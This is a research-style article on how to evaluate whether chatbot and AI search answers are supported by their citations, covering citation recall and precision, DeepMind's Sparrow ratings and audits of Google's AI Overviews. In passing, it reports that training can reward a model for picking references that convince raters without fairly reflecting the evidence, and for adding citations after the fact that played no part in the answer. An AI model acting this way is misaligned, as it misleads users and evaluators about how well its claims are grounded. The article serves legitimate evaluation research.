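Checking whether responses are understandable, as well as supported, can change a comparison between systems. Without special training for the task, one small model produced understandable responses 43.0% of the time, and 82.6% of those were supported. After training, the figures were 99.0% and 87.9%. The support rates differ by about five percentage points, but the share of all responses that were both understandable and supported rose from 36% (0.430 × 0.826) to 87%.

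The raters had no background in linguistics, and their agreement with one another partly reflects shared leniency. Two of the paper's authors judged 50 of the conversational responses more carefully, and individual raters agreed with them 78% of the time on whether the evidence supported the response. Many of the disagreements were about names. For example, raters accepted a response that described a charity founded by John Mayer, but the authors rejected it because the passage called its subject only "mayer". A rater who doesn't know the subject can therefore apply the test consistently, but may be less strict than its designers intended.

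### Citation recall and citation precision

A response with several sentences and links needs more than one yes-or-no verdict. Liu and colleagues use two measures. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. If a chatbot put a hundred links after each sentence and only one of them fully supported it, recall would be 100% and precision 1%. If it wrote twenty sentences and put a single supporting link after one of them, precision would be 100% and recall 5%.

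For simplicity, Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement. They exclude questions to the user and the chatbot's remarks about itself, and require a citation for every statement about the outside world. Raters use Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test to decide whether the cited pages together fully support the sentence. They also mark each citation as giving full, partial or no support.

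Suppose a chatbot gives this three-sentence answer about the Eiffel Tower, with four cited pages.

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889. | Page A gives the opening date. | Yes |
| It served as the entrance to a world's fair and remained the tallest structure in the world until 1930. | Page B covers only the fair. Page C covers only the height record. | Yes, by B and C together |
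| More than five million people visit it in a normal year. | Page D describes the lifts. | No |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so citation recall is 2/3, or 67%. For precision, page A counts because it fully supports its sentence, and page D does not count. Pages B and C each support only part of their sentence, but both count because together they support all of it. Precision is therefore 3/4, or 75%. Liu and colleagues combine the two measures in an F1 score, which here is 2 × 0.67 × 0.75 / (0.67 + 0.75) = 0.71. The sentence about visitors may well be true, but it gets no credit under either measure.

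The rule for partial support has some odd effects. If page C were about something else, the second sentence would lose its full support, and page B would stop counting too. That one bad link would lower recall to 33% and precision to 25%. If page C instead covered both the fair and the record, it would support the sentence alone, and page B would become redundant. Recall would stay at 67%, but precision would fall to 50% even though the evidence had improved.

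Other researchers use the same names for looser rules. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a language model is the grader, and it is instructed to pass a cited extract on precision if the extract supports some key points of the statement. With page C off topic, page B would still pass, and precision would be 50% instead of 25%. Two studies can therefore report different citation precision for the same response.

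Software now makes many of these judgements. An early checker, described in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), used a model that decides whether one text implies another. It matched human verdicts 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. It could not recognise partial support, so people had accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant.

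### Search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues applied their measures to four search engines that wrote answers with citations. They sent each one 1,450 queries in February and March 2023, including past Google searches, Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Across all four, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Raters also rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each response was helpful and informative.

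| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat had by far the worst citation support and the highest usefulness score. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of -0.96 between precision and perceived usefulness, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship. The four pairs of averages in the table reproduce this figure, so it seems to rest on four data points. The usefulness scores also span less than 0.3 of a point. The result shows that users' impressions are a poor substitute for checking the citations, but it doesn't show that better citations make an individual response less useful.

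Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, and a source almost always supports a statement copied from it. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. The cited pages supported those statements, but the statements did not answer the question. Menick and colleagues include their question about plausibility to catch this kind of response.

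Support also depended on the type of question. Recall was 58.5% for Google searches that a Wikipedia passage could answer and 44.3% for the exam topics, which a chatbot can rarely answer from a single page. A support rate measured on easy factual questions would therefore probably overestimate support on open-ended ones.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed figures for health questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their program, SourceCheckup, breaks medical answers into statements and checks whether the cited sources support them. They tested seven language models on 800 questions that represent common medical queries, which produced about 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses lacked full support, and some sources contradicted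 the response. Doctors who independently assessed the material reached similar results.

OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well. About 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. If unsupported statements were spread randomly, 51% of responses with only two statements would contain at least one (1 - 0.7²). Unless the responses were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them.

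Newer audits often examine deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from FACT, an evaluation that checks whether the page at a cited address supports the claim. The share of accurate citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. These rates are higher than most from 2023, but the questions and marking rules differ, so the comparison isn't a direct measure of progress.

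*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an audit of commercial research agents, warns that high scores for working links and relevant pages may hide factual failures and give users a false sense of trust. Evaluators may be tempted to measure only links and relevance because both are easy to check automatically.

Agents also make it less clear what counts as evidence. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, several research programs write short notes, and another program turns these into a report. Raters compare each sentence of the report with the notes, the plan and a list of verified links. They must also look for citations elsewhere in the report, because the source for a sentence may appear a paragraph earlier or in a list at the end. This procedure can help locate where a mistake arose. But if a note misreads a web page and the report repeats the note accurately, raters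 will pass the sentence even though a user who opens the page will find no support for it.

### When the source is wrong

Nakano and colleagues had raters consider whether each reference was trustworthy, to keep them from passing claims like the one from the mistaken travel page. The training helped, but the system still quoted some very unreliable pages when asked questions designed around common misconceptions. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

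Some sources mislead only when quoted out of context. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked the answer as supported, though their comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues had not prepared the raters for fiction or satire and expect that clearer guidance would reduce the problem.

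Another reply is to score the quality of sources separately, as Rashkin and colleagues recommend. For health information, *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the question of whether a source exists and supports the claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Adequacy depends on factors such as a study's design, its date and the patients it covered. Judging it takes some of the expertise that raters were not supposed to need, which reduces the method's advantage. However, an evaluator can rate a source once and reuse the rating for other claims that cite it for a similar purpose.

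### True claims without a source

Some true claims have no passage that backs them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". Few pages are likely to state this, and proving it from sources would mean checking every president's occupations. Hardly anyone writes that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, so a system that has to quote something has an incentive to repeat the slogan that it gives you wings. Their system, GopherCite, did better when asked what percentage of the brain people use, because many articles debunk the myth that it is only 10%.

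Ordinary conversation creates a similar difficulty. Rashkin and colleagues tested replies from a collection of chats in which each reply comes with a fact from Wikipedia. Raters understood all the human-written replies but found only 15.6% of them fully supported by the attached fact, compared with 92.4% of replies from a model trained to stay close to its source. People probably added opinions and other knowledge, as they do in conversation, and that doesn't make their replies false.

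Evaluators disagree about which statements can go without a citation. Nakano and colleagues accept common knowledge without a reference. Liu and colleagues want a citation even for "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *DEEPRUBRIC* exempts introductions, transitions and summaries of claims that already have citations. A stricter rule lowers citation recall for the same response, so a study needs to state which rule it used.

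Defenders of the method can also reply that "unsupported" doesn't mean "false", and that a chatbot that can't find a source should say so or decline to answer. When GopherCite declined the 30% of Google questions where its answers were least convincing, the share of its answers that passed both tests rose from 80% to over 90%. Some of the withheld answers may have been correct.

### What a single passage leaves out

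GopherCite attaches one quotation to each answer, but some conclusions follow only from several sources. Liu and colleagues' rule for combining partial support works when each page supports one part of a sentence, but it doesn't help when the sources disagree. A chatbot might cite a medical study that found a benefit and omit several later studies that failed to reproduce it. The citation would fully support a sentence about the benefit, and a rater who saw only that citation would have no reason to object.

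Nakano and colleagues point out that their training procedure rewards a model for finding references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't reflect the evidence fairly. Their system tended to accept whatever a question assumed, which they saw as an early sign of this problem, and they expected it to get worse with more capable models.

Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both suggest debate as a remedy. A second model would search for evidence against the claim, and the rater would compare the two sets of passages. This could also help with negative claims, because the rater could accept the statement about presidents if the second model couldn't name a counterexample. Debate would not settle a statistical claim, such as how many Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly proposes that research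 agents link each key claim to specific evidence, show contradictions between sources and make checking take little effort. The last two aims are somewhat at odds, since weighing conflicting passages takes a reader longer than checking a single quotation.

### Citations added after the answer

A chatbot may also produce an answer from memory and then look for a page to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their terms, a citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped to cause the statement. A model that can name Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory can cite a page confirming this without having used the page, and the response will look the same as one taken from the page.

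Some systems are designed to write the whole answer first and search for citations afterwards. GopherCite reads the search results, writes the answer, and then selects a quotation. Menick and colleagues say they do not try to ensure that the quotation reflects why the model gave the answer.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. They gave it questions from Google users with five Wikipedia passages each and recorded which words the model attached citations to. They then added one of these cited phrases, usually two to four words long, to the end of a different document and ran the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" alone is not evidence of which penguin is the largest, so the model should not have cited the altered document for that answer.

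Command R+ evidently chose many citations by matching words. When a random document contained the phrase, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for documents that the model had identified as relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful, because the researchers planted the phrases. The altered documents were often already on the right topic, which may have made them look like reasonable sources. Adding text also changed the model's input, and the model repeated its original statement in only 63% to 70% of cases. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model and call for work on others.

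The planted phrases did not support the model's statements, so a careful rater would have rejected many of these citations anyway. Checking support can't detect a citation that backs the claim but played no part in producing it. This hardly matters to someone verifying one fact, because a reliable page that gives the capital of Germany is good evidence whether or not the model used it to produce the answer. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are complex and a reader may trust a citation without being able to judge it fully. When sources disagree, a model that has already settled on an answer can cite the one page that agrees with it, and a rater who sees only that page will mark the answer as supported.

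## A study that rated answers and evidence separately

An evaluator can also rate an answer and its cited evidence separately. Glaese and colleagues did this in 2022 for Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built to answer factual questions and follow-ups.

Two of Sparrow's answers received different verdicts on truth and support. When a user asked for the most performed Shakespeare play, Sparrow named *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, said it had been staged 118 times, and quoted a web page with that number. The quote supported the answer, but the answer was false because the number came from a sample of 1,000 productions and was not the total. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, Sparrow correctly answered caffeine and taurine, but the passage it quoted did not support the part about taurine.

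These two faults need different fixes. Sparrow needed to read more of the page about Shakespeare, whereas the Red Bull answer only needed a better quotation. If a study gives each response a single pass or fail for truth and support together, both answers fail and the developer can't tell why.

Sparrow's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, the DeepMind safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes Sparrow as a proof of concept that was not ready for release. It could use only one short extract from the web at a time. The rating procedure doesn't depend on Sparrow's limitations, so an evaluator could apply it to a current chatbot.

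### What the 78% support rate leaves out

To produce a reply, Sparrow drafts four answers without evidence. It also writes two search queries, takes up to two Google results for each, and drafts an answer from an extract of at most about 500 characters from each result. Two other models, trained on human judgements, then score all the drafts. One predicts which draft people would prefer, and the other predicts whether a draft breaks any of DeepMind's rules, such as the rule against giving medical advice. The user sees the draft with the best combined score, along with its extract if it has one.

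In the main evaluation, paid raters first read the conversation up to the user's latest question and said whether the chatbot should search the internet. They then judged each response that included evidence on plausibility and support, the two tests Menick and colleagues had used for GopherCite. If a response had no evidence, they judged its plausibility and said whether facts from the internet could support it.

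Sparrow attached evidence to 84% of the responses for which raters thought it was needed. Of 220 responses with evidence, raters found 78% both plausible and supported. These figures imply that about 66% of the responses that needed evidence had it and were both plausible and supported (0.84 × 0.78). The 78% excludes the 16% without evidence, some of which were probably fine. When Sparrow gave no evidence although raters had asked for it, they decided in about half the cases that it wasn't needed after reading the response. In other cases Sparrow had declined a medical question, as its rules required.

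Glaese and colleagues do not treat the 78% as a measure of correctness, because raters did not have to decide whether a response was true or look anything up, and because the figure excludes responses without evidence. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) explains that raters judged plausibility and support because checking Sparrow's answers for correctness is difficult even for experts. To get a rough figure for correctness, some of the paper's authors checked answers themselves in a smaller study.

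### The two-step procedure

The researchers collected 200 conversations, 100 with Sparrow and 100 with a baseline that could not search. The baseline was Chinchilla, the language model from which DeepMind had trained Sparrow, with a prompt containing instructions and an example conversation. The participants lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers asked them to put factual questions and follow-ups to the chatbot. They did not tell participants what the chatbot's rules were or ask them to make it break any. Each participant talked to both systems, in random order. Both systems took at least six seconds to reply, so that differences in speed would not affect the ratings.

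Some of the authors then rated the responses in two steps:

1. They ignored any evidence and rated the response as false, mostly false, unsure, mostly true or true, using general knowledge and external sources. If it needed no checkable claims, as in small talk or questions about Sparrow itself, they marked it "not applicable".
2. If the response had evidence, they rated whether that evidence was helpful and sufficient to verify it. This scale also had five points, from "not supportive/irrelevant" to "supportive".

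To calculate the share of correct responses, the researchers excluded "unsure" and "not applicable" ratings, then counted "true" and "mostly true" as correct and "false" and "mostly false" as incorrect.

Here is how this would work for an invented conversation about the Eiffel Tower with seven responses.

| Response | Attached evidence | Correctness rating | Evidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889. | A page with the opening date | True | Supportive |
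| Gustave Eiffel's company built it in about two years. | A page that names the company but gives only the starting date | True | Mostly supportive |
| It was the tallest structure in the world until 1931. | A page about the lifts | Mostly true (the year was 1930) | Not supportive |
| Painters repaint it every two years. | A travel page with the same mistake | False (it is about every seven years) | Supportive |
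| About 300 couples get engaged at the top each year. | None | Unsure | None |
| It stands near the Seine. | None | True | None |
| I'm a computer program, so I have never been there. | None | Not applicable | None |

Five responses have a usable correctness rating, and four of them are rated "true" or "mostly true", so the correctness rate is 80%. If only "true" counts, the rate is 60%. Four responses have an evidence rating, and three of those ratings are "supportive" or "mostly supportive", so the support rate is 75%.

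Neither rating can replace the other, even though the rates of 80% and 75% are close. Only four responses have both ratings, and the ratings conflict on two of them. The response about the tallest structure is correct but unsupported, and the one about painting is supported but false. An evaluator can find such conflicts only by keeping both ratings for every response.

### Correctness and trust

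The published results cover correctness and, separately, trust. After each conversation, participants rated the AI's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Baseline without search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated true | 44% | 63% |
| Responses rated true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Conversations in which the participant found the AI trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
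| Conversations in which the participant found the AI very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

About 80% of Sparrow's responses were true or mostly true, and 18% were false or mostly false, about half the baseline's 37%. Sparrow leads by 19 percentage points whether or not "mostly true" counts as correct. Counting it also adds 19 points to each system's score, so the choice of cut-off matters as much as the choice of chatbot. By coincidence, 63% is both Sparrow's score for "true" alone and the baseline's score for "true" and "mostly true" combined, so a reader who mixed up the rows could conclude that the systems were equally good. The paper's error margins seem too narrow for its stated 90% confidence, though Sparrow's lead is large.

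Participants also trusted Sparrow more. They may have noticed that its answers were better, or the quotations, which the baseline never showed, may have reassured them. The study can't separate these explanations, but one conversation suggests that people can trust Sparrow even when it makes a serious mistake. A participant who experiences synaesthesia, a mixing of the senses, asked whether it was linked to IQ. Sparrow replied that, according to a research paper, there was no link. The authors rated this reply "mostly false", but the participant, who had worried that seeing colours and lights was a sign of lower mental capacity, was relieved and later gave Sparrow the top rating for trustworthiness.

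### The released ratings

The paper reports no overall result for the second step, so it doesn't show how often a true answer in these conversations had poor evidence. However, DeepMind released the transcripts with both ratings beside each response, and anyone can count the combinations. In the first seven Sparrow conversations on the page, 47 responses have two usable ratings.

| | Supported or mostly supported | Unsupported or mostly unsupported |
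|---|---|---|
| True or mostly true | 41 | 5 |
| False or mostly false | 1 | 0 |

Participants gave all seven of these conversations the best rating, and 98% of the responses in the table are correct, compared with 82% in the whole study. These conversations therefore can't show how often the two verdicts usually conflict. Even in this favourable selection, a study that judged only support would have failed five responses that the authors considered correct.

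The individual responses also show how hard the ratings are to make. The only incorrect but supported response in the table is about synaesthesia and IQ. Its quotation backs two of its three sentences, on mental training and on how common synaesthesia is. The quotation doesn't back the sentence that answers the question, and it even mentions that the training can raise IQ. A stricter rater would have marked the response as unsupported, leaving no incorrect but supported responses in the table.

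Another problem is that the lowest point on the evidence scale combines "not supportive" with "irrelevant". One participant asked whether Sparrow could catch kennel cough, a dog disease. Sparrow replied that it has no body and added a description of the disease, copied almost word for word from the quoted page. The authors gave the evidence the lowest rating, presumably because a description of the disease has little to do with whether a computer program can catch it. Yet the quotation supports the description. The authors could have recorded both facts by rating relevance and support separately.

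Some of the correctness ratings are simply wrong:

- Sparrow said that house sparrows no longer belong to the genus *Passer*, and the authors rated the response "true". The species is still called *Passer domesticus*. This response is among the five in the table that count as correct but unsupported.
- In August 2022, the baseline said that Robert Downey Jr. had never won an Oscar. The authors rated this "false", but he did not win one until 2024.
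- The baseline gave the second-fastest time for the men's 200 metres as 19.30 seconds, by Yohan Blake in 2011. The authors rated this "true", but Blake ran 19.26.

These mistakes go in both directions, so they may partly cancel out in the averages, but they matter more in table cells with only a few responses. DeepMind calls the ratings "cursory" and warns readers not to consider them reliable.

### Who did the rating

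The raters had helped to build Sparrow, and they could easily tell which system they were rating because only Sparrow showed evidence. They may have wanted it to do well, even if they tried to be fair. They were told to ignore the evidence in the first step, which suggests that they could see it then. A convincing quotation could have influenced the correctness rating, and a link to a relevant page would have made Sparrow's claims quicker to check than the baseline's. If the raters gave up on more of the baseline's claims and marked them "unsure", those claims did not count towards its score.

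Rashkin and colleagues' method avoids a similar problem by hiding the source until the rater has finished the first step. An evaluator could do the same here by removing the evidence from every response and mixing the two systems' responses. Different people could rate correctness and support. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, separate tasks can prevent one judgement from affecting another, but they cost much more.

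Glaese and colleagues don't report how often the authors agreed with one another on correctness or support. They do report that the paid raters agreed 67% of the time on a different task, choosing the best of three responses. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of the field, encourages researchers to publish such figures with their ratings, and some later studies have done so. In *VISTA* (2025), linguistics students judged claims from conversations against documents the researchers supplied. Their agreement was 0.832 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The students did not have to search for evidence, so agreement on Sparrow's answers might well have been lower.

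Niwa and colleagues used a more thorough procedure to judge correctness. Their three annotators recorded the page and passage behind each verdict, and two other people discussed the claims that remained unsettled and chose a final label. Two more people then relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. These two already had the passage from the original judgement, so the 94% shows that people read the same evidence in the same way, but not that they would have found the same evidence themselves.

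Researchers who use several raters can also notice an unusual one. In *TRACE* (2026), five people judged 90 responses from three simple tourism recommenders, and one of them gave consistently higher scores and reported fewer errors than the rest. If that person had worked alone, the systems would have looked better. The study also recorded problems with quotations separately from factual errors, as Glaese and colleagues had done. Raters found irrelevant citations in 61.1% of the responses and factual errors in 23.3%.

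### Whether the comparison was fair

Each conversation took its own course, so the two systems did not answer the same questions. The first questions should have been similar on average, because every participant talked to both systems. But follow-ups depend on earlier replies, and a bad first reply can lead to a series of errors. One participant asked the baseline how many Premier League games the football club Bournemouth had won. The baseline got it wrong, the participant kept objecting, and the authors rated six replies as false because of one gap in the model's knowledge.

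Giving both systems the same recorded conversation and comparing only their next replies, as in OpenAI's replay method, would remove this difference. But this test wouldn't show how each system's mistakes affect the rest of a conversation, which may matter to users as much as the first mistake.

It is also unclear why Sparrow did better. Unlike the baseline, Sparrow could search, had further training on human judgements, and chose the best of up to eight drafts. Search probably explains part of the gap, since the baseline could not know about recent events. In August 2022 it told a participant that the next Marvel film would be *Black Widow*, due in November 2020. Choosing between drafts seems to have helped too, at least with evidence. In the main evaluation, the share of one version's answers rated supported and plausible rose from 57% to 76% when it chose from eight drafts. Glaese and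 colleagues give no such breakdown for correctness, and conclude only that there is some evidence that search and training for better evidence made the answers more correct. To separate the causes, they would have had to rate more versions, such as the baseline with search and Sparrow without it.

The study is also limited because the authors did not judge whether responses were helpful. When a participant asked the baseline which games were like *Overcooked*, it gave that game's makers and release year. The authors rated this "true", although it doesn't name a similar game. Someone else asked what stars are and got a reply about the uses of stardust, which the authors also rated "true". The paid raters' question about plausibility partly covers helpfulness. An evaluator who adopts the two-step procedure could add a third rating for whether the response answers the question.

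Leaving out "not applicable" responses has a similar effect. One participant asked the baseline how many people had been at the Glastonbury festival that year, and it said it did not know because it was not connected to the internet. None of its six replies in that conversation counted towards its correctness rate, but the participant gave it the lowest rating for trustworthiness. The baseline's 63% therefore covers only the responses that made a checkable claim.

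### Two standards for "correct"

Glaese and colleagues' general definition of "correct" requires common sense or a trustworthy source to support every factual claim. They prefer this definition because it is cautious and human raters can apply it. It is stricter about doubtful claims than the fact-checking in the small study, where a rater who could not settle a claim marked it "unsure" and the response was then excluded from the calculation.

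In the invented conversation, the 80% correctness rate leaves out the claim about couples getting engaged because the rater was unsure about it. If the rater had looked for a trustworthy source and found none, the response would count as a failure under the definition, and the rate would fall to 67% (four out of six). In the seven real conversations, the authors rated 47 responses as true or mostly true, one as mostly false and two as unsure. The rate is 98% without the unsure responses and 94% if they count as failures. The gap between the two rates would be wider for a chatbot that makes many claims nobody can check.

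*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) uses a rule close to the stricter standard. Raters may use Google, but should count a sentence as factual only if they can find sources for every claim in it. They may answer "unable to decide" when a sentence contains no claims. Under this rule, fewer doubtful cases can drop out of the results, but the results depend on how well the raters search.

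Neither of Glaese and colleagues' standards specifies which sources to trust. They say they did not investigate this, and the small study left it to the authors' judgement. They also point out that their definition doesn't cover conclusions that require combining many sources. To find the most performed Shakespeare play, for example, someone would have to collect records from many theatres, and a single page might not be enough. A fact-checker who can consult several sources is more likely to answer such a question, but may still be unsure.

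## How often the two judgements disagree

Glaese and colleagues found that 82% of Sparrow's responses were true or mostly true, and that 78% of its responses with evidence were plausible and supported. These figures come from different conversations, but even if they came from the same ones, they would not show how many responses were both correct and supported.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 responses, all with evidence, of which 80 are correct and 78 are supported by their evidence. At most 78 can be both correct and supported, because only 78 are supported. At least 58 must be both, because only 20 responses are incorrect. The table shows these two extremes and the split we would expect if the two judgements were independent.

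| | Largest overlap | Unrelated verdicts | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 78 | 62.4 | 58 |
| Correct but unsupported | 2 | 17.6 | 22 |
| Incorrect but supported | 0 | 15.6 | 20 |
| Incorrect and unsupported | 20 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Total with conflicting verdicts | 2 | 33.2 | 42 |

If the true answers and the supported answers overlap as much as possible, an evaluator who judges only support would misjudge the truth of only two responses. If they overlap as little as possible, the same evaluator would pass 20 false answers and fail 22 true ones. The published rates would be the same in both cases, at 80% true and 78% supported.

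The range for the overlap is narrower when either rate is close to 0% or 100%, because its width equals the smallest of four shares: correct, incorrect, supported and unsupported. In the example, the smallest share is the 20% of responses that are incorrect, so the range is 20 points wide. For a system that is correct 91% of the time, the range can't be wider than nine points.

### Oumi's audit of Google's AI Overviews

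Google's AI Overviews are close to that level on one set of test questions. The start-up Oumi judged the overviews for both correctness and support at the request of the New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. The article also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, and Webb describes the method for Oumi.

Oumi searched Google for each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model to answer the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. A program ran each search in a browser, expanded the overview, collected the cited evidence and took a screenshot, which another program converted to text. Most links in an overview lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept only the overviews where every link did and it could find every passage.

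Two language models then graded each overview. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's reference answer, though Webb calls this grader GPT-4 at one point. Oumi's own HallOumi++ checked whether the cited passages supported each claim in the overview.

Overall accuracy rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3. For Gemini 3, Oumi had 1,609 usable overviews and published figures for two of the four combinations. The totals on the right are calculated from Oumi's counts.

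| | Every claim supported | At least one claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 630 (39%) | 842 (52%) | 1,472 (91%) |
| Incorrect | Not published | Not published | 137 (9%) |

The verdicts conflicted in at least 52% of the overviews. If all 137 incorrect overviews were fully supported, the figure would be 61%. On this measure, support is a bad substitute for correctness. An evaluator who failed every overview with an unsupported claim would have rejected 842 correct overviews, which is at least 86% of all those rejected.

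The missing cells matter because a false answer with good backing is the hardest kind for a user to catch. The share of fully supported overviews that were correct could be anywhere from 82% (630 of 767), if every incorrect overview was fully supported, to 100%, if none were. Oumi presumably has the counts and could publish them.

Oumi also counted 4,876 separate claims and found 67% of them supported. The rate was about 68% in correct overviews and roughly 50% in incorrect ones, so support and correctness were somewhat correlated. However, these figures compare support for individual claims with the correctness of the overview's answer as a whole, so a supported claim in an incorrect overview may still be true.

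### Did support get worse?

The newspaper article reported that, for Gemini 2, the links did not fully support 37% of correct answers, and for Gemini 3, 56%. In Webb's chart, these figures are shares of all overviews, including incorrect ones, for only the 158 questions that produced a usable overview in both rounds.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
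| Correct with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct answers that lacked full support (calculated) | 42% | 60% |

As a share of correct answers, the rise is therefore from 42% to 60%. A change that large is unlikely to be chance, even with 158 questions, but these are less than 4% of SimpleQA and may not be typical. On the same questions, the number of correct answers rose by about eight, which could be luck, especially since Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same search seconds apart.

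If the pattern holds more widely, Gemini 3 would have looked like an improvement to a developer who tracked only accuracy and a decline to one who tracked only support.

### How the method widens the gap

Few overviews were fully supported, largely because Oumi's support grader checked every claim, while its correctness grader checked only the answer to the question asked. Overviews had three claims on average. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, only 30% of three-claim overviews would be fully supported (0.67³), however often they answered the question correctly.

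A fairer comparison would check whether the cited passage supports the claim that answers the question. HallOumi++ labels each claim, so Oumi could probably have made this comparison. The mismatch also makes overviews look more accurate than they are, because one that gave the right opening year for the Eiffel Tower but named the wrong architect would still count as correct.

The definition of evidence was narrow too. HallOumi++ received the cited passages with their page titles and addresses, but not the rest of each page. If a cited passage gave the tower's opening date and the next paragraph gave its height, a claim about the height would count as unsupported, even though a user could easily find it by clicking the link. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have read more than the passages it cited.

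In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) gave their grader whole pages and used more ordinary questions than Oumi's. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and extracted 98,020 claims from the overviews that appeared. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of these claims, against 33% in Oumi's audit. About 4% of the claims conflicted with their sources, and the retrieved text didn't address another 7%. They did not check whether the claims were true. Because their searches and grader differed from Oumi's, the comparison can't isolate the effect of reading whole pages, but it does suggest that Oumi's figure is a poor guide to AI Overviews in general.

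The sample may also have been unusual, since only 37% of the searches produced a usable overview (1,609 in total). Google showed no overview for some questions, and other overviews were unusable because of their links. Overviews that cite passages on ordinary web pages may be better or worse supported than those that cite PDF files or whole pages.

The right verdict can be unclear even when the sources are available. When Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview said 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. One link led to a Facebook post that gave no date, another led to a travel blog that was vague about the date, and the Wikipedia page gave both years. A grader looking for any sentence that backs the answer could pass it, while a reader who noticed the contradiction would not. Other failures are simpler, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine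 out of ten times, study finds*. When asked about a river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism page but took the wrong river's name from it.

### How reliable was the support grader?

Oumi tested its grader by hand on 25 accurate overviews, which would contain about 75 claims at the average length. Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. With so few overviews, the true error rates could be several times higher. The sample also included no incorrect overviews.

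A larger check of a related model gave worse results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used the public version of HallOumi to judge whether statements in Google's overviews of health questions were supported, and two people judged 100 of the same statements. HallOumi's judgements matched theirs on 81. It marked as supported 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported and 9.1% of those they considered unsupported, so its mistakes mostly understated how well the overviews were supported. Correcting for these mistakes raised the estimated share of supported statements from 47.1% to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%).

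If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates, it would report that 67% of claims were supported when the true share was 86%. The real gap is probably smaller, because Oumi says HallOumi++ is more accurate than the public version, and it checked short factual answers instead of medical advice. But nobody outside Oumi could test this when the results came out, because the company had not released the model.

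HallOumi++ also sorts claims into finer categories, including "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge". Webb does not explain which of these counted as unsupported. If "common knowledge" did, an overview could be counted as not fully supported because it included a well-known fact that its sources don't state, such as that Paris is in France.

Oumi also has a commercial interest. It sells a platform on which customers can build models like HallOumi, and a high rate of unsupported claims helps promote that platform. This is a reason to want an independent check of more than 25 overviews, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

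### Google's objections

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study "has serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not represent what people search for. Google prefers a version with checked answers and about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points, and asks whether Oumi should have to test Google's product on Google's own questions.

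Errors in the reference answers could explain part of the 9% error rate. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's items were faulty, so if the overviews were right on all of those and the grader marked them wrong, the true error rate would be about 6%. Faulty items would hardly affect the results on support, since HallOumi++ compared the claims with the cited passages, not with SimpleQA's answers. Correcting those items might even increase the number of answers counted as correct but unsupported.
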